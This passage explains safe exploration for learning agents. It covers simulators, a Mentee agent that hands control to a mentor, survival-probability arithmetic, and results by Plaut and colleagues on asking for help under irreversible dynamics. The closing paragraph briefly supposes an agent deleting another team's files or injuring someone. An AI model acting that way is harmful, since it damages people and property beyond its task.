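Simulation lets an agent make fatal mistakes harmlessly. Sequoia's interviewer pointed out that several companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulators. Javed replied that large teams of engineers have to build each simulator and repair it whenever it differs too much from reality, and that he would rather have agents learn their own model of the world. But engineers have an advantage with fatal mistakes because they can simulate a bridge collapse that happened to someone else, while an agent's own model may not include that danger until a bridge collapses under the agent.

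### Asking a mentor

Another option is to let somebody more knowledgeable explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching and otherwise acts on its current beliefs. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to 0.

An approximate version of Mentee ran on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a penalty of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. On average it outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The test made the generous assumption that the mentor knows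 every trap. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, because it can still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure the danger directly. An agent's chance of surviving is the product of its chances at each step:

chance of survival = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where μ₁ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step 1, and so on. Small differences build up quickly. Over 1,000 steps, a mentor with a 99.99% chance at each step survives 90% of the time, while an agent with 99.9% survives 37% of the time.

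The usual standard for a good learner is therefore too weak. A learner whose total loss grows like √T loses 100 apples in 10,000 steps and 1,000 apples in a million. That is excellent because the loss per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, but 1,000 irreversible accidents would be a disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead requires the total extra risk, compared with the mentor, to approach 0 as the planned number of steps grows.

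Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, because any learner either constantly asks for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in ordinary, harmless conditions, the agent can approach the mentor's level of safety while asking less and less often. An orchard robot could learn a rule such as "never cross wet planks" from a few questions, but it would have to keep asking if every bridge were dangerous for a different reason.

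Software agents have one further protection, because their owners can copy them. If one of 100 robots falls through a bridge, the other 99 can learn from the fall. But a backup restores only the agent, not the files it deleted from another team's storage, and it cannot undo an injury to someone under the bridge.
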